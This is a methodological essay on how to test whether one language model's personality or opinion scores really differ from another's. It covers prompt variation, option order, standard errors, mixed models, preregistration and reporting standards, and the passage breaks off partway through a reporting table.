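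The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are good evidence for the narrower claim that capable models can produce coherent answers and recognisable writing for a described personality. That supports using a questionnaire to check whether a model has taken on an assigned character. To show that one commercial assistant is more agreeable than another, researchers need balanced items and evidence from the assistants' ordinary behaviour, with no character assigned to either.

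## When a difference between two models survives

Suppose models A and B answer a questionnaire with balanced keying under many neutral prompts, and A's average extraversion score is 0.30 higher. The gap is larger under some prompts, and B scores higher under others. Before asking whether the difference survives, the researcher has to define it, because "A is more extraverted than B" is too vague to test.

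### Stating the claim

A testable claim specifies the two model versions, the instrument, the range of prompts, the weight each prompt gets and the smallest difference that counts. An example is that the September version of A scores at least 0.10 higher than the September version of B on the ten extraversion items of the IPIP questionnaire, when scores are averaged over neutral English prompts with equal weights.

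Whether a difference between two models survives can depend on the range of prompts tested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on various traits in several deployment contexts, such as news. Rewording the prompt significantly changed 8.9% of the results, while changing the context changed 35.6%. So a difference that holds across paraphrases of one neutral instruction may not hold when the models are used in a product.

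Weights matter when the lead varies between uses. Suppose A leads by 0.40 in a companion app and by 0.10 in customer service, but trails by 0.20 as a coding assistant. With equal weights, A leads by 0.10. If coding makes up 70% of actual use, customer service 20% and the companion app 10%, A trails by 0.08. Weighting each prompt equally isn't neutral, because a researcher who writes two prompts for the companion app instead of one doubles its weight.

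Researchers also have to specify whether they claim that model A leads on average or under every reasonable prompt. The second claim is much harder to establish, and most criteria test only one of the two.

### Criteria and the cases they misjudge

Directional consistency, which Crainic and colleagues used for their partisan signal, is the easiest criterion to understand, but it ignores the size of the difference. If model A leads by 0.02 under all 60 prompts, consistency is 100% even though the lead is too small to matter.

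*More Than Just Style* (2026) tested whether training models towards particular personality preferences still moved their answers in the same direction when a prompt pushed the other way. The direction held in 102 of 138 results. In one of those 102, the opposing prompt removed about two-fifths of the effect. Training had raised the share of a particular answer from 84.24% to 92.86%, but the share was 89.40% with the opposing prompt. The paper also counts a shift of exactly zero as keeping the direction, so a result could pass with no effect left.

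The median difference describes size, but it can hide a large minority of contrary results. If A leads by 0.3 under 42 prompts and trails by 0.9 under the other 18, the median is 0.3. An interval for the median, calculated by resampling the 60 prompts, would also stay at 0.3, even though A's average score is 0.06 lower than B's.

A joint test of the specification curve can decisively reject chance even if A's lead disappears when the researcher reverses the scale, as in the earlier eight-specification example. With enough repeated runs, the test will also detect the lead of 0.02, even though a lead that small is useless.

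Under a worst-case criterion, a claimed difference between two models fails if a single run reverses it. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports a difference that met this criterion. A smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one on six visual tasks, and it stayed ahead in all 17 further runs, 11 with reordered options and six with the original order. The paper notes that a presentation effect shared by both models can't create such an advantage, but that a difference in their sensitivity to option position could. The six tasks were also among the ten strongest cases in the study, so the advantage could shrink without changing sign.

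Judging a difference by its worst case puts thorough researchers at a disadvantage, because adding a specification can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the earlier example, with a true lead of 0.1 and ten repeats, each written-answer specification had about an 8% chance of showing the wrong sign through sampling noise alone. Across 60 such specifications, the chance of at least one false reversal is over 99%. Researchers should therefore rerun any specification that reverses before treating the reversal as real. In *On the Limits of Scale*, rerunning with the options in their original order moved the advantage by up to 11 points in either direction, about as much as reordering them did.

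Studies of many models more often report rank-reversal rates. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) defines the rate as the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark changes when the answer options rotate. A panel of ten models has 45 pairs. If A and B constantly swap places and no other pair does, the rate is only 2.2%, which could mislead a reader who cares about A and B into thinking their order is stable.

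A single rate for a whole ranking also doesn't show which positions are secure. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then resampled the prompts and rebuilt the ranking many times. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, but the top two kept theirs in only 68%, so the ranking could be used to identify the worst model but not the best.

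A low number of reversals also doesn't show that the answers are right. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, a correction that used reversed options made answers depend less on option order, partly by making some of them consistently wrong.

The remaining criterion is a minimum difference worth caring about, which Vaccaro recommends fixing before collecting data. Used alone, this criterion can accept a difference that arose by chance. An estimate of 0.35 exceeds a minimum of 0.10, but if its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.75, the true difference could plausibly be below the minimum. The criterion can also reject a real difference if the researcher takes the minimum from studies of people. Models differ less from one another than people do on some traits, so 0.2 may be a large difference between two models.

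### Ninety specifications, five paraphrases

Most of these criteria become misleading if the researcher miscounts the evidence. The 90-specification design for two models combined five versions of the items with other choices, so it contains only five samples of item wording, however often the researcher reuses them. Schwager and colleagues built 3,125 prompts for each item, but these contained only five different task instructions.

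With five versions of the items, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/32, even if A leads under all five. The test works like the earlier one that swapped the two models' labels item by item, but here each swap reverses the sign of A's average lead under one version. Five versions give 2⁵, or 32, combinations of signs. If A leads under every version, the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed are equally extreme, so both count toward the p-value.

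| Independent wordings | Combinations of signs | Lowest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

If A led in all 90 specifications and the researcher flipped the sign of each difference separately, the p-value would be about 10⁻²⁷. It would be that small because the calculation treats 90 related results as independent. The design also had only three wordings of the system prompt, so the p-value for a claim about system prompts in general can't be lower than 0.25.

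A t-test on the five differences can give a p-value below 0.05 because it assumes that differences across wordings are normally distributed. Five values are too few to check that assumption.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses the same kind of test with questions as the units. It first averages each question's results over both option orders, so the two orders don't count as separate evidence. It then randomly swaps the clean prompt with one containing language errors, 10,000 times. To compare two models, it uses each question's change from the clean prompt to the faulty one. The test supports conclusions about similar questions. A researcher who wants conclusions about similar prompts has to swap whole prompts, and with only five prompts the p-value couldn't fall below about 0.06, even with 10,000 random swaps.

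Repeated runs are even easier to miscount. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers a model that gives identical answers every time it is tested. If a researcher counts each rerun as new data, the p-value can become arbitrarily small. Suppose model A beats model B on six items, B beats A on two, and they tie on the rest. A sign test gives p = 0.29. Counting ten identical runs as separate data turns this into 60 against 20, and p falls below 0.00001 even though the repeats add no information.

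Repeated runs at a higher temperature add information only about sampling noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeating one prompt can't show how another phrasing would change the results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating repeated replies as if they came from separate participants, which makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than on the number of replies.

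*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces a version of this problem in psychology to Clark, who described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about language in general from an experiment whose results may depend on the particular words it used.

### The standard error of a difference

Prompt effects that A and B share cancel out of the difference between their scores, which leaves each model's own reaction to the prompt. If those reactions are independent and each has a variance of V(mp), the difference under one prompt has a variance of 2V(mp). Averaging over P independently sampled prompts gives

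SE(A − B) = √(2 V(mp) / P)

The table uses an interaction variance of 0.20 and an average lead of 0.30, with enough repeats to make sampling noise negligible.

| Prompts | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 2.6 |

With eight prompts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.83, so the researcher can't tell which model is ahead. With 30, it runs from 0.06 to 0.54. A researcher who expects a true lead of 0.30 and wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 35 prompts.

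If each prompt has R repeats and the noise in one run has a variance of V(e), the standard error is √(2(V(mp) + V(e)/R)/P). More repeats shrink only the noise term. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of limit in benchmarks where a language model scores other models' answers. With one judge, adding test items could not remove the interaction between the judge and the model being tested.

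Anand also calculates the smallest difference a study can detect at the 95% level as 1.96 times the standard error. In the personality example, this is 1.2 points with one prompt, 0.44 with eight and 0.23 with 30. Across Anand's four sets of test items, with 30 items, one judge and one run, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. The panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, so these limits are probably too high for a panel of good judges.

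Repeating a request may also not produce a new reply. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models at first answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with a stored copy of an earlier reply, so sampling noise appeared to be zero.

The formula assumes that both models react equally strongly to prompts. The uneven shifts that Shao and colleagues measured suggest that this may be false. The simplest solution is to calculate A's lead under each prompt, take the standard deviation of those leads and divide it by √P. This also accounts for related models that react to prompts in similar ways.

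### A mixed model for several crossed factors

Most studies vary several parts of the prompt at once. A mixed model can estimate the difference between two models while keeping track of how many versions of each part the study contains. For model m, option order o, item wording w and system prompt wording s, the trait score is

X = μ + a(m) + g(o) + h(m,o) + b(w) + d(s) + u(m,w) + v(m,s) + e

The terms a, g and h are the fixed effects of the model, the option order and their interaction. The terms b and d are the effects that an item wording or a system prompt has on both models, u and v are the model-by-prompt interactions, and e is everything left over. We treat b, d, u and v as random effects because wording is a random facet. Messing makes the same division, treating models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately.

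Subtracting B's score from A's removes g, b and d. With W item wordings, S system prompts and N specifications in a balanced design, the standard error of the average difference is

√(2(V(u)/W + V(v)/S + V(e)/N))

Averaging over specifications shrinks the variance from each factor only according to the number of versions of that factor. Suppose the interaction variance of 0.20 consists of 0.10 for item wording, 0.06 for the system prompt and 0.04 for everything else, and the study has five item wordings, three system prompts and 60 written-answer specifications. The standard error is √(2(0.10/5 + 0.06/3 + 0.04/60)), or 0.29, so a lead of 0.30 is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Treating the 60 specifications as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 and wrongly put the lead at 3.7 standard errors from zero.

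Errors of this size occur in practice. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, which also involved variation between judges, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In his simulations, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from prompts and judges stayed the same.

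The researcher could get a much more precise estimate from 60 specifications by crossing fewer factors. If the researcher used 30 prompts, each with its own item wording and system prompt wording, and ran each in both option orders, the standard error would fall from 0.29 to 0.11. The fully crossed design is better for finding out which part of the prompt causes the variation, but it is a poor way to find out which model scores higher.

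Leaving out the interaction terms defeats the purpose of the model. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a model with effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, but no interactions. It warns that the residual therefore contains those interactions as well as noise between repeats. If a personality researcher left out the interactions, the software would divide the variance of the model-by-prompt interaction by the number of specifications instead of the number of prompts, and would report too small a standard error.

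The data can support only a limited number of interactions. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It includes two-way interactions as random effects, because estimating hundreds of them as fixed effects would overfit. It leaves out the three-way interaction because one score per combination is not enough to separate that interaction from noise.

A mixed model also can't make up for having very few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tested its method on simulated data with three phrasings. The estimates were right on average, but any single estimate was imprecise.

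Rohrer and colleagues argue that a multiverse ultimately leads to a model of this kind, which they call multilevel. The model replaces a count of results with an estimate and accounts for the dependence between specifications. They warn that this dependence can make a multiverse look more certain than it is.

### A trend that reversed with the answer options

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a result can pass several robustness checks and still fail an important one. The study measured opinions rather than personality. The researchers trained three small open models on survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They varied the share of training answers that reflected the first group's view from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

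They then took the questions on which each model sided with one of the two groups and measured how often it sided with the first. The models' answers were more lopsided than the answers they were trained on, so when most of the training answers were Democratic, an even larger majority of a model's answers were Democratic.

To check the result, Liu and colleagues repeated the training for one pair of groups with two more random seeds, and the pattern held. They also asked the questions in four new ways. Two rewordings, one of which asked which statement was closer to the model's own view, gave results broadly similar to the original. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the trend, in some cases severely. Listing the options in reverse order, while still numbering them from 1 upwards, reversed the trend in most cases, so that models trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them.

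Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned preferences for option labels. If the Democratic answer to a two-option question is number 2 in training, a model can learn to answer "2" without learning anything about the opinion. When the options are reversed, the same "2" becomes the Republican answer. Other results in the paper support this explanation. On a separate reasoning test, where "1" was correct for 51% of the questions, the trained models chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time.

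Option labels don't fully explain the preference. Some of it carried over when Liu and colleagues used the trained models to answer mathematics problems and trained other models on those answers, which had no numbered options. However, the evidence supports a trend only for options in the order used in training. The paper's main text concludes that the exaggeration is a general phenomenon and not an artefact of one experimental choice, but the results with reversed options contradict this.

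Several of the usual criteria would not have revealed the problem. Four of the five ways of asking kept the original order, so directional consistency could reach 80%, and adding five more paraphrases could raise it to 90%. More random seeds wouldn't have helped, because they vary the training, not the question.

The models' training on a single option order probably made the reversal unusually severe, but Liu and colleagues found that option order also mattered for three ordinary instruction-tuned models. Reversing the options affected those models' answers more than any other change did. In contrast, Einwiller and colleagues found that reversal had little effect on the average authoritarianism score of 17 models. A researcher can't know in advance which pattern two particular models will follow.

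### Whether a fixed threshold can be defended

A single rule, such as requiring 95% directional consistency, does not suit every study because the expected consistency depends on how strongly the models react to prompts. If A's lead varies normally across prompts with mean δ and standard deviation τ, A will lead on a proportion Φ(δ/τ) of prompts, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

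In the example with an interaction variance of 0.20, τ is √0.40, or 0.63. If A's average lead is 0.30, it scores higher under only 68% of prompts, and writing more prompts won't change that. Reaching 95% would take an average lead of about 1.04 points, which is very large on a five-point scale. With 30 prompts, the claim that A scores higher on average is well supported, but B still has about a one in three chance of scoring higher on a user's new prompt. Using a 95% rule would therefore mean rejecting a true claim about the average, but a rule based on the average can't support the claim that A leads under every prompt, which is false here.

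Thresholds based on chance are too lenient. Crainic and colleagues' permutation threshold of about 49%, for example, is far too low to show that a result is dependable.

A minimum difference in points also does not transfer between studies. In Anand's study, the smallest detectable difference varied by a factor of two across sets of test items, even with the same judges and scale. Messing's method depends on which prompts and judges go into the pilot study, and Messing recommends using it as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule.

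Fixed thresholds stop researchers from choosing a standard after seeing the results. The threshold can differ between studies, as long as researchers set it before collecting the data and give a reason that readers can dispute. A company choosing between two assistants might care only about differences that users would notice, while a researcher studying the effects of training might care about much smaller ones.

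### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines the methods above and is not an established standard. The 95% level and the minimum of 0.10 are conventions that a researcher could reasonably change.

1. State the claim in full, including the weights and the minimum difference. Use an instrument with balanced keying, or correct for uneven keying, because the later steps can't detect a response bias that every prompt shares.
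2. Separate the choices with only a few versions of interest, such as option order, from those with many possible versions, such as wording. Each combination of the first kind, for example written answers with "Very Accurate" first, is a condition.
3. Write at least six independent prompts, each with its own wordings. Use a pilot study and the standard error formula to work out how many more the claim needs.
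4. Give every prompt to both models in every condition, with enough repeats to make sampling noise small. Rerun any surprising reversal.
5. In each condition, calculate A's average lead and its 95% interval across prompts.

The lead is present in a condition if the whole interval is above the minimum, absent if the whole interval is below it, and unclear if the interval includes it. The outcome follows from the pattern:

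- **Survives:** the lead is present in every condition.
- **Holds only under named conditions:** the lead is present in some conditions and absent in others.
- **Fails:** the lead is absent in every condition.
- **Undetermined:** any other pattern.

These invented intervals for A's lead show one case of each, with a minimum of 0.10:

| Trait | "Very Inaccurate" first | "Very Accurate" first | Outcome |
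|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Survives |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.30 to 0.02 | Holds only with "Very Inaccurate" first |
| Openness | −0.08 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Fails |
| Neuroticism | −0.02 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.48 | Undetermined |

When one model must lead the other in every condition, adding conditions makes a false "survives" less likely. Searching for any condition where the lead holds becomes more likely to produce a false finding as conditions are added, since with 20 conditions one may pass by luck. A researcher who finds a lead this way should therefore test that condition again with new wordings before relying on the result.

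The procedure tests claims about an average. A single reversal that persists when the researcher reruns it refutes the claim that A leads under every reasonable prompt, and no number of successes can prove that claim. The share of prompts under which A leads is worth reporting whatever the outcome, so that readers know what to expect from a prompt of their own.

"Fails" requires intervals narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters, so a small study that finds no significant difference will usually be undetermined. In a study with one condition, even the 30-prompt example is undetermined, because its interval of 0.06 to 0.54 includes the minimum of 0.10. With about 40 prompts, the interval would lie above 0.10 if the average stayed at 0.30. The researcher should fix the final number of prompts after the pilot. Adding more until the interval clears the minimum would raise the false-positive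 rate, as adding participants after a nonsignificant test did in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues.

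## Preregistration and what a study should report

A minimum difference, a list of prompts and a rule for combining results protect against a false finding only if the researcher sets them before seeing the data. Readers can't tell from the finished paper when the researcher set them, but they can check a preregistration, which is a dated commitment to the hypotheses, methods and analyses, published before data collection.

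Medicine adopted preregistration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists followed after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

### Four safeguards against different problems

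Preregistration is easy to confuse with three related practices that also make research more trustworthy.

| Practice | What the researcher does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Files a dated plan before collecting data | The researcher may have chosen the analysis after seeing the results |
| Registered report | Submits the plan to a journal, which reviews it and agrees to publish whatever the result | Journals may publish mostly positive results |
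| Open code and data | Publishes the scripts, prompts and replies | Other people may be unable to reproduce the numbers |
| Multiverse analysis | Runs every reasonable specification | The result may depend on one arbitrary choice |

Apart from registered reports, which always include preregistration, a study can use any of these practices without the others. A researcher could preregister a single prompt, follow the plan exactly and publish all the code, yet report a lead that reverses when the answer options are reversed. Another could run 60 specifications but choose which to include after seeing which favour the hypothesis.

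### The evidence from psychology

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, expressed published effects as correlations and found a median of 0.16 in preregistered studies, significantly lower than in studies without preregistration. Among the preregistered studies, the 16 registered reports averaged 0.18 and the other 73 averaged 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

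This comparison doesn't prove that preregistration makes reported effects smaller, because researchers chose whether to preregister. Those who did may have studied subtler effects, worked in different branches of psychology or used larger samples. Sample size matters because a small study can reach significance only with a large effect, so published small studies tend to report large effects.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have smaller effects, fewer positive results or fewer statistical errors. The paper therefore does not support the claim Vaccaro cites it for, that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

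Van den Akker and colleagues' result doesn't show that preregistration is useless. A plan can be so vague that it rules out very little, and researchers can depart from it without reporting it.

Parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities, also provides some evidence for registered reports. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe an early version of registered reports in that field, which produced fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles. If psychic abilities don't exist, every significant result in the field is a false positive, so fewer of them would be an improvement. But these researchers also chose how to publish, so the comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the difference.

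The case for preregistering studies of language models rests mainly on the reasoning of Simmons and colleagues and of Gelman and Loken. A p-value has its stated meaning only if the data did not influence the choice of analysis, and a dated plan is evidence of that.

### A template for language model studies

In a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI systems. Most of the template's fields cover choices that don't arise in experiments with human participants.

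A study should report the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", along with the version of the provider's interface and the access date. For an open model, it should give the file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and any quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The researcher should also state in advance what they will do if the provider withdraws or updates a model before testing ends. Otherwise, they could choose between the old and new results.

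The preregistration should include the full text of every prompt, including system messages, instructions and examples. A description such as "a neutral instruction" is not enough, because two neutral instructions can produce different scores.

**Settings.** The settings to record include temperature, random seeds, limits on reply length, and top-p and top-k, which restrict the model to its most probable next tokens. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some leading models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. For those models, the plan should record that the provider controls it.

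**Retries and refusals.** Under the template, the researcher states a retry limit and a rule for refused, malformed or filtered replies. The rule can be to exclude these replies, fill in a value, ask again or count them as a separate category. Fixing the rule in advance stops the researcher from choosing the option that favours the hypothesis, but doesn't make it a good rule. For example, a plan that allows five attempts, like the one Shao and colleagues used, can still give a score to an item that the model usually refuses to answer.

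**Judges.** If other models rate the answers, the plan should include each judge's version and prompt, and state what to do when judges disagree or refuse to rate an answer.

A study should report how many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilot runs and whether the results influenced the hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. This can be legitimate, but readers need to know that it happened.

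Pilot runs can mislead more in language model studies than in human ones. Suppose models A and B are equally agreeable on average, but A's lead varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.63, as in an earlier example. The most favourable of fifteen prompts would show A ahead by about 1.1 points on average. In a human study, a lucky pilot result usually shrinks when the researcher recruits new participants. Here, the lead would come back in every new run of the same prompt, because the models really do differ on that prompt. The researcher could preregister the prompt, collect new replies and confirm a difference that doesn't exist across prompts in general. The confirmatory study therefore needs new prompts as well as new replies.

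**Confirmatory and exploratory analyses.** A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis stated in advance, while an exploratory one looks for patterns worth testing later. For each confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. The researcher can also report exploratory results if they are labeled as exploratory.

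**Staged designs.** The template lets a researcher use early results to settle later details if the plan states the rule in advance. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%. Personality items have no correct answers, so a study of traits needs a different trigger. It could use 30 prompts if the pilot standard deviation of A's lead is below 0.4 and 60 otherwise. This rule depends on how much the lead varies, not on whether A is ahead, because a rule that added prompts only when A was behind would favour A.

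Researchers must also confirm that data collection has not begun, and say whether they will share the raw outputs, processed data and code. They can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. Vaccaro recommends that journals and conferences at least ask whether a study was preregistered and, if not, why not.

### Registering a whole multiverse

Vaccaro suggests that researchers preregister the full set of models, prompts and settings instead of choosing one prompt, along with an aggregation rule for drawing one conclusion from the separate results. They then have to report every result in the set, including those that go against the hypothesis.

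The preregistered plan should list the specifications in a file, with one row per specification, so that readers can check the list against the published results. If some combinations can't run, such as scoring by token probabilities with a provider that doesn't release them, the plan should name them as exclusions. If the researcher will run only a random sample of the specifications, the plan should include the sampling code and its random seed. The plan should also explain why the options for each choice are treated as equivalent and state what happens if a specification produces no usable score.

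META-REP's *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool* guides researchers through defining such a list. It is for decisions about data processing and analysis, but a researcher could also enter option order or system prompt wording.

The aggregation rule matters because different rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. In this invented example, A's lead over B on agreeableness under eight prompts is 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.10.

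| Rule | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the average lead is above 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.44 | A is more agreeable |
| A leads under at least 95% of prompts | 87.5% | The claim fails |
| A leads under every prompt | Lowest lead is −0.10 | The claim fails |

A researcher who chose the rule after seeing these numbers could report either conclusion. The first rule tests a claim about the average, while the other two test how consistently the lead holds across prompts. The plan should use the rule that matches the study's claim.

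Vaccaro's three examples of an aggregation rule are a specification curve, hierarchical pooling (which combines the results in a mixed model) and a worst-case summary. A curve only displays the results, so a researcher who registers one also has to say which statistic will decide the outcome. The median, the directional consistency and the joint test can lead to different conclusions.

### A sample entry

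This invented entry preregisters the claim that model A is more agreeable than model B. It follows the decision procedure for differences between two models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A scores at least 0.10 higher than B on agreeableness, averaged over neutral English prompts with equal weights |
| Models | A, version of 15 September 2026; B, version of 2 September 2026; both through the provider's programming interface. If either changes during testing, start again with the new version and report both sets of results |
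| Items | The ten agreeableness items of the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed |
| Prompts | The 60 prompts in the attached file, each with its own wording of the items, instruction and system prompt, and each in both option orders |
| Settings | Default temperature, reasoning off, one item per fresh context, five repeats, no stored replies |
| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026, with all requests in random order |
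| Extraction | Accept a reply that contains exactly one number from 1 to 5, using the attached script |
| Retries and refusals | Resend only after a connection error. If a model gives no usable answer to an item under a prompt, drop that item for both models. If either model fails to answer more than 5% of requests, make no confirmatory claim |
| Scoring | Recode the reverse-keyed items, average each kind of item separately, then average the two results |
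| Aggregation | For each option order, calculate A's average lead over the 60 prompts and its 95% interval |
| Decision | The claim survives if both intervals are entirely above 0.10 |
| Pilot | Six prompts on both models, none of them reused. A's average lead was 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.60 across prompts. One earlier answer format left 30% of replies without a number, so we replaced it |
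| Exploratory | The other four traits, and the effect of system prompt wording |

The plan requires 60 × 2 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 12,000 requests. If the pilot figures are right, the standard error in each option order will be 0.60/√60, or 0.08, and each interval will have about an 89% chance of being above 0.10, so the chance that both pass is at least 78%. However, six pilot prompts give only a rough estimate of the lead, with a standard error of 0.24, so the true chance could be much lower.

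The entry leaves few choices open, so readers would notice if the researcher later dropped an awkward prompt, switched to the median or tested only the option order that favours A. The plan can still be wrong. For example, if one person wrote all 60 prompts, the prompts may share a style that favours A.

### Objections and replies

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They write that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" (quoted in Vaccaro). They think preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from running many versions.

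Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, since a researcher can try specifications until one works and readers won't see the failures. This account of the problem is convincing. The further claim, that preregistration restores the limit that cost used to impose, is weaker because registering a study is also easy. If no real difference exists and a researcher registers 20 independent studies, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Preregistration helps in this case only if readers can find all 20 registrations.

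Vaccaro also points to PROSPERO, a register for systematic reviews. Registering reviews has become widely accepted, even though reviewers can reanalyse published studies with very little effort. This doesn't show that registration has made reviews more accurate.

Horton and colleagues are right that cheap reruns have a benefit, because several independent teams could test the same claim with their own prompts. That would be better evidence than one preregistered study, but someone has to do the reruns while the provider still offers the models.

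Another objection is that a researcher can search first and register afterwards. Vaccaro replies that the template requires researchers to disclose pilot runs, and that a public record makes lying riskier. This is the weakest of the replies, as Vaccaro partly concedes by noting that dishonest researchers can always lie. Unlike a secret human study, a secret model study doesn't require recruiting and paying people, and it can take an afternoon and leave records only in the researcher's account. Disclosure mainly helps honest researchers describe their search accurately.

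Some stronger safeguards depend less on the researcher's honesty. A researcher could register the plan before the provider releases one of the models, which rules out an earlier search on that model, or register a method for generating prompts and let someone else draw the prompts after the registration date.

Critics also object that any registered prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts that no single study can cover every reasonable specification, but replies that the researcher can register a multiverse. This is a good reply, though some arbitrariness remains because the researcher still chooses the specifications. Registration shows that the results did not influence that choice, but the specifications may still be unrepresentative.

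Open code is not enough on its own because, as Vaccaro points out, it reproduces only the final version of the study and doesn't reveal the versions that failed. This answers the further objection that open code is sufficient because anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro also doubts that busy reviewers will test alternatives, which is plausible, but offers no data. Open code does have one advantage over preregistration, which is that a sceptic can change one line to reverse the options and see whether the result holds.

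A researcher can preregister a plan to report an estimate and its interval instead of a significance test. They can still report unexpected discoveries as exploratory and test them in a new study.

### What published studies leave out

Many published studies omit details needed to repeat the measurement. *Validating LLMs in social science*, a review from July 2026, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept.

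| Detail | Papers that reported it, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Model | 26 |
| Prompt | 22 |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | 11 |
| Handling of unusable answers | 10 |
| How the researchers extracted an answer from the reply | 4 |

The figure for models is too high, because the review counted papers that gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". Among the papers that described how they handled unusable answers, the methods differed widely. One study discarded material that triggered a content filter, while another asked the model again until it gave a number.

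Answer extraction was the most neglected detail. A model's token probabilities and written answers can disagree, so readers need to know which of them a study used to tell whether its scores describe what the model wrote.

These figures may not apply to personality studies. Of the 27 papers, 25 used models to label or code data, and the review generally excluded research on models' own behaviour. The two coders worked on separate halves of the papers and one then checked the other's work, but the review includes no independent measure of their agreement.

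Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard. Their abstract lists six choices that researchers leave undisclosed: the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples. The abstract doesn't give the standard's requirements, but a standard limited to those six choices would not cover option order, answer extraction or refusals.

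### Which details experts agreed on

The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues is more explicit. It covers studies that use language models as tools and studies of the models themselves. The researchers began with 29 possible items, revised them after 68 experts rated them, and then asked 80 experts to vote on the remaining 22. The checklist includes the 14 items that received more than two-thirds of the votes.

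All 80 experts voted to require the exact model version, and 98.8% voted to require the exact prompts. Support was also high for requiring settings such as temperature and the number of runs (93.8%), system-wide instructions (87.5%), and human validation of the outputs (85%). Only 48.8% voted to require a comparison with other models or methods, and 36.2% an explanation of the prompt design. Full conversation transcripts received 66.2%, one vote short of passing. The rejected items remain in the online version as optional.

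Feuerriegel and colleagues report that some experts rejected items they considered valuable because those items didn't apply to every kind of study. A low vote therefore doesn't mean an item is unimportant for personality research. The experts were offered authorship of the paper, and most worked in North America or Europe.

None of the 14 checklist items covers preregistration or the number of prompts tried, so a researcher could complete the whole checklist and still report only the most favourable of fifteen prompts. The supplement does mention that researchers could manipulate results through prompts and settings, and that preregistration may be needed.

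### A reporting standard in two tiers

The tables below combine published recommendations with requirements inferred from the evidence on response bias, prompt effects and differences between models. "Checklist" refers to the 14-item checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, "template" to Vaccaro's preregistration template, and "review" to *Validating LLMs in social science*. Entries marked "inferred" are not requirements in any of these sources.

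The first table is a minimum for any claim about a model's trait, such as a score of 4.2 on agreeableness.

| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, means of access and test dates | A provider can change a model without changing its name | Checklist, template |
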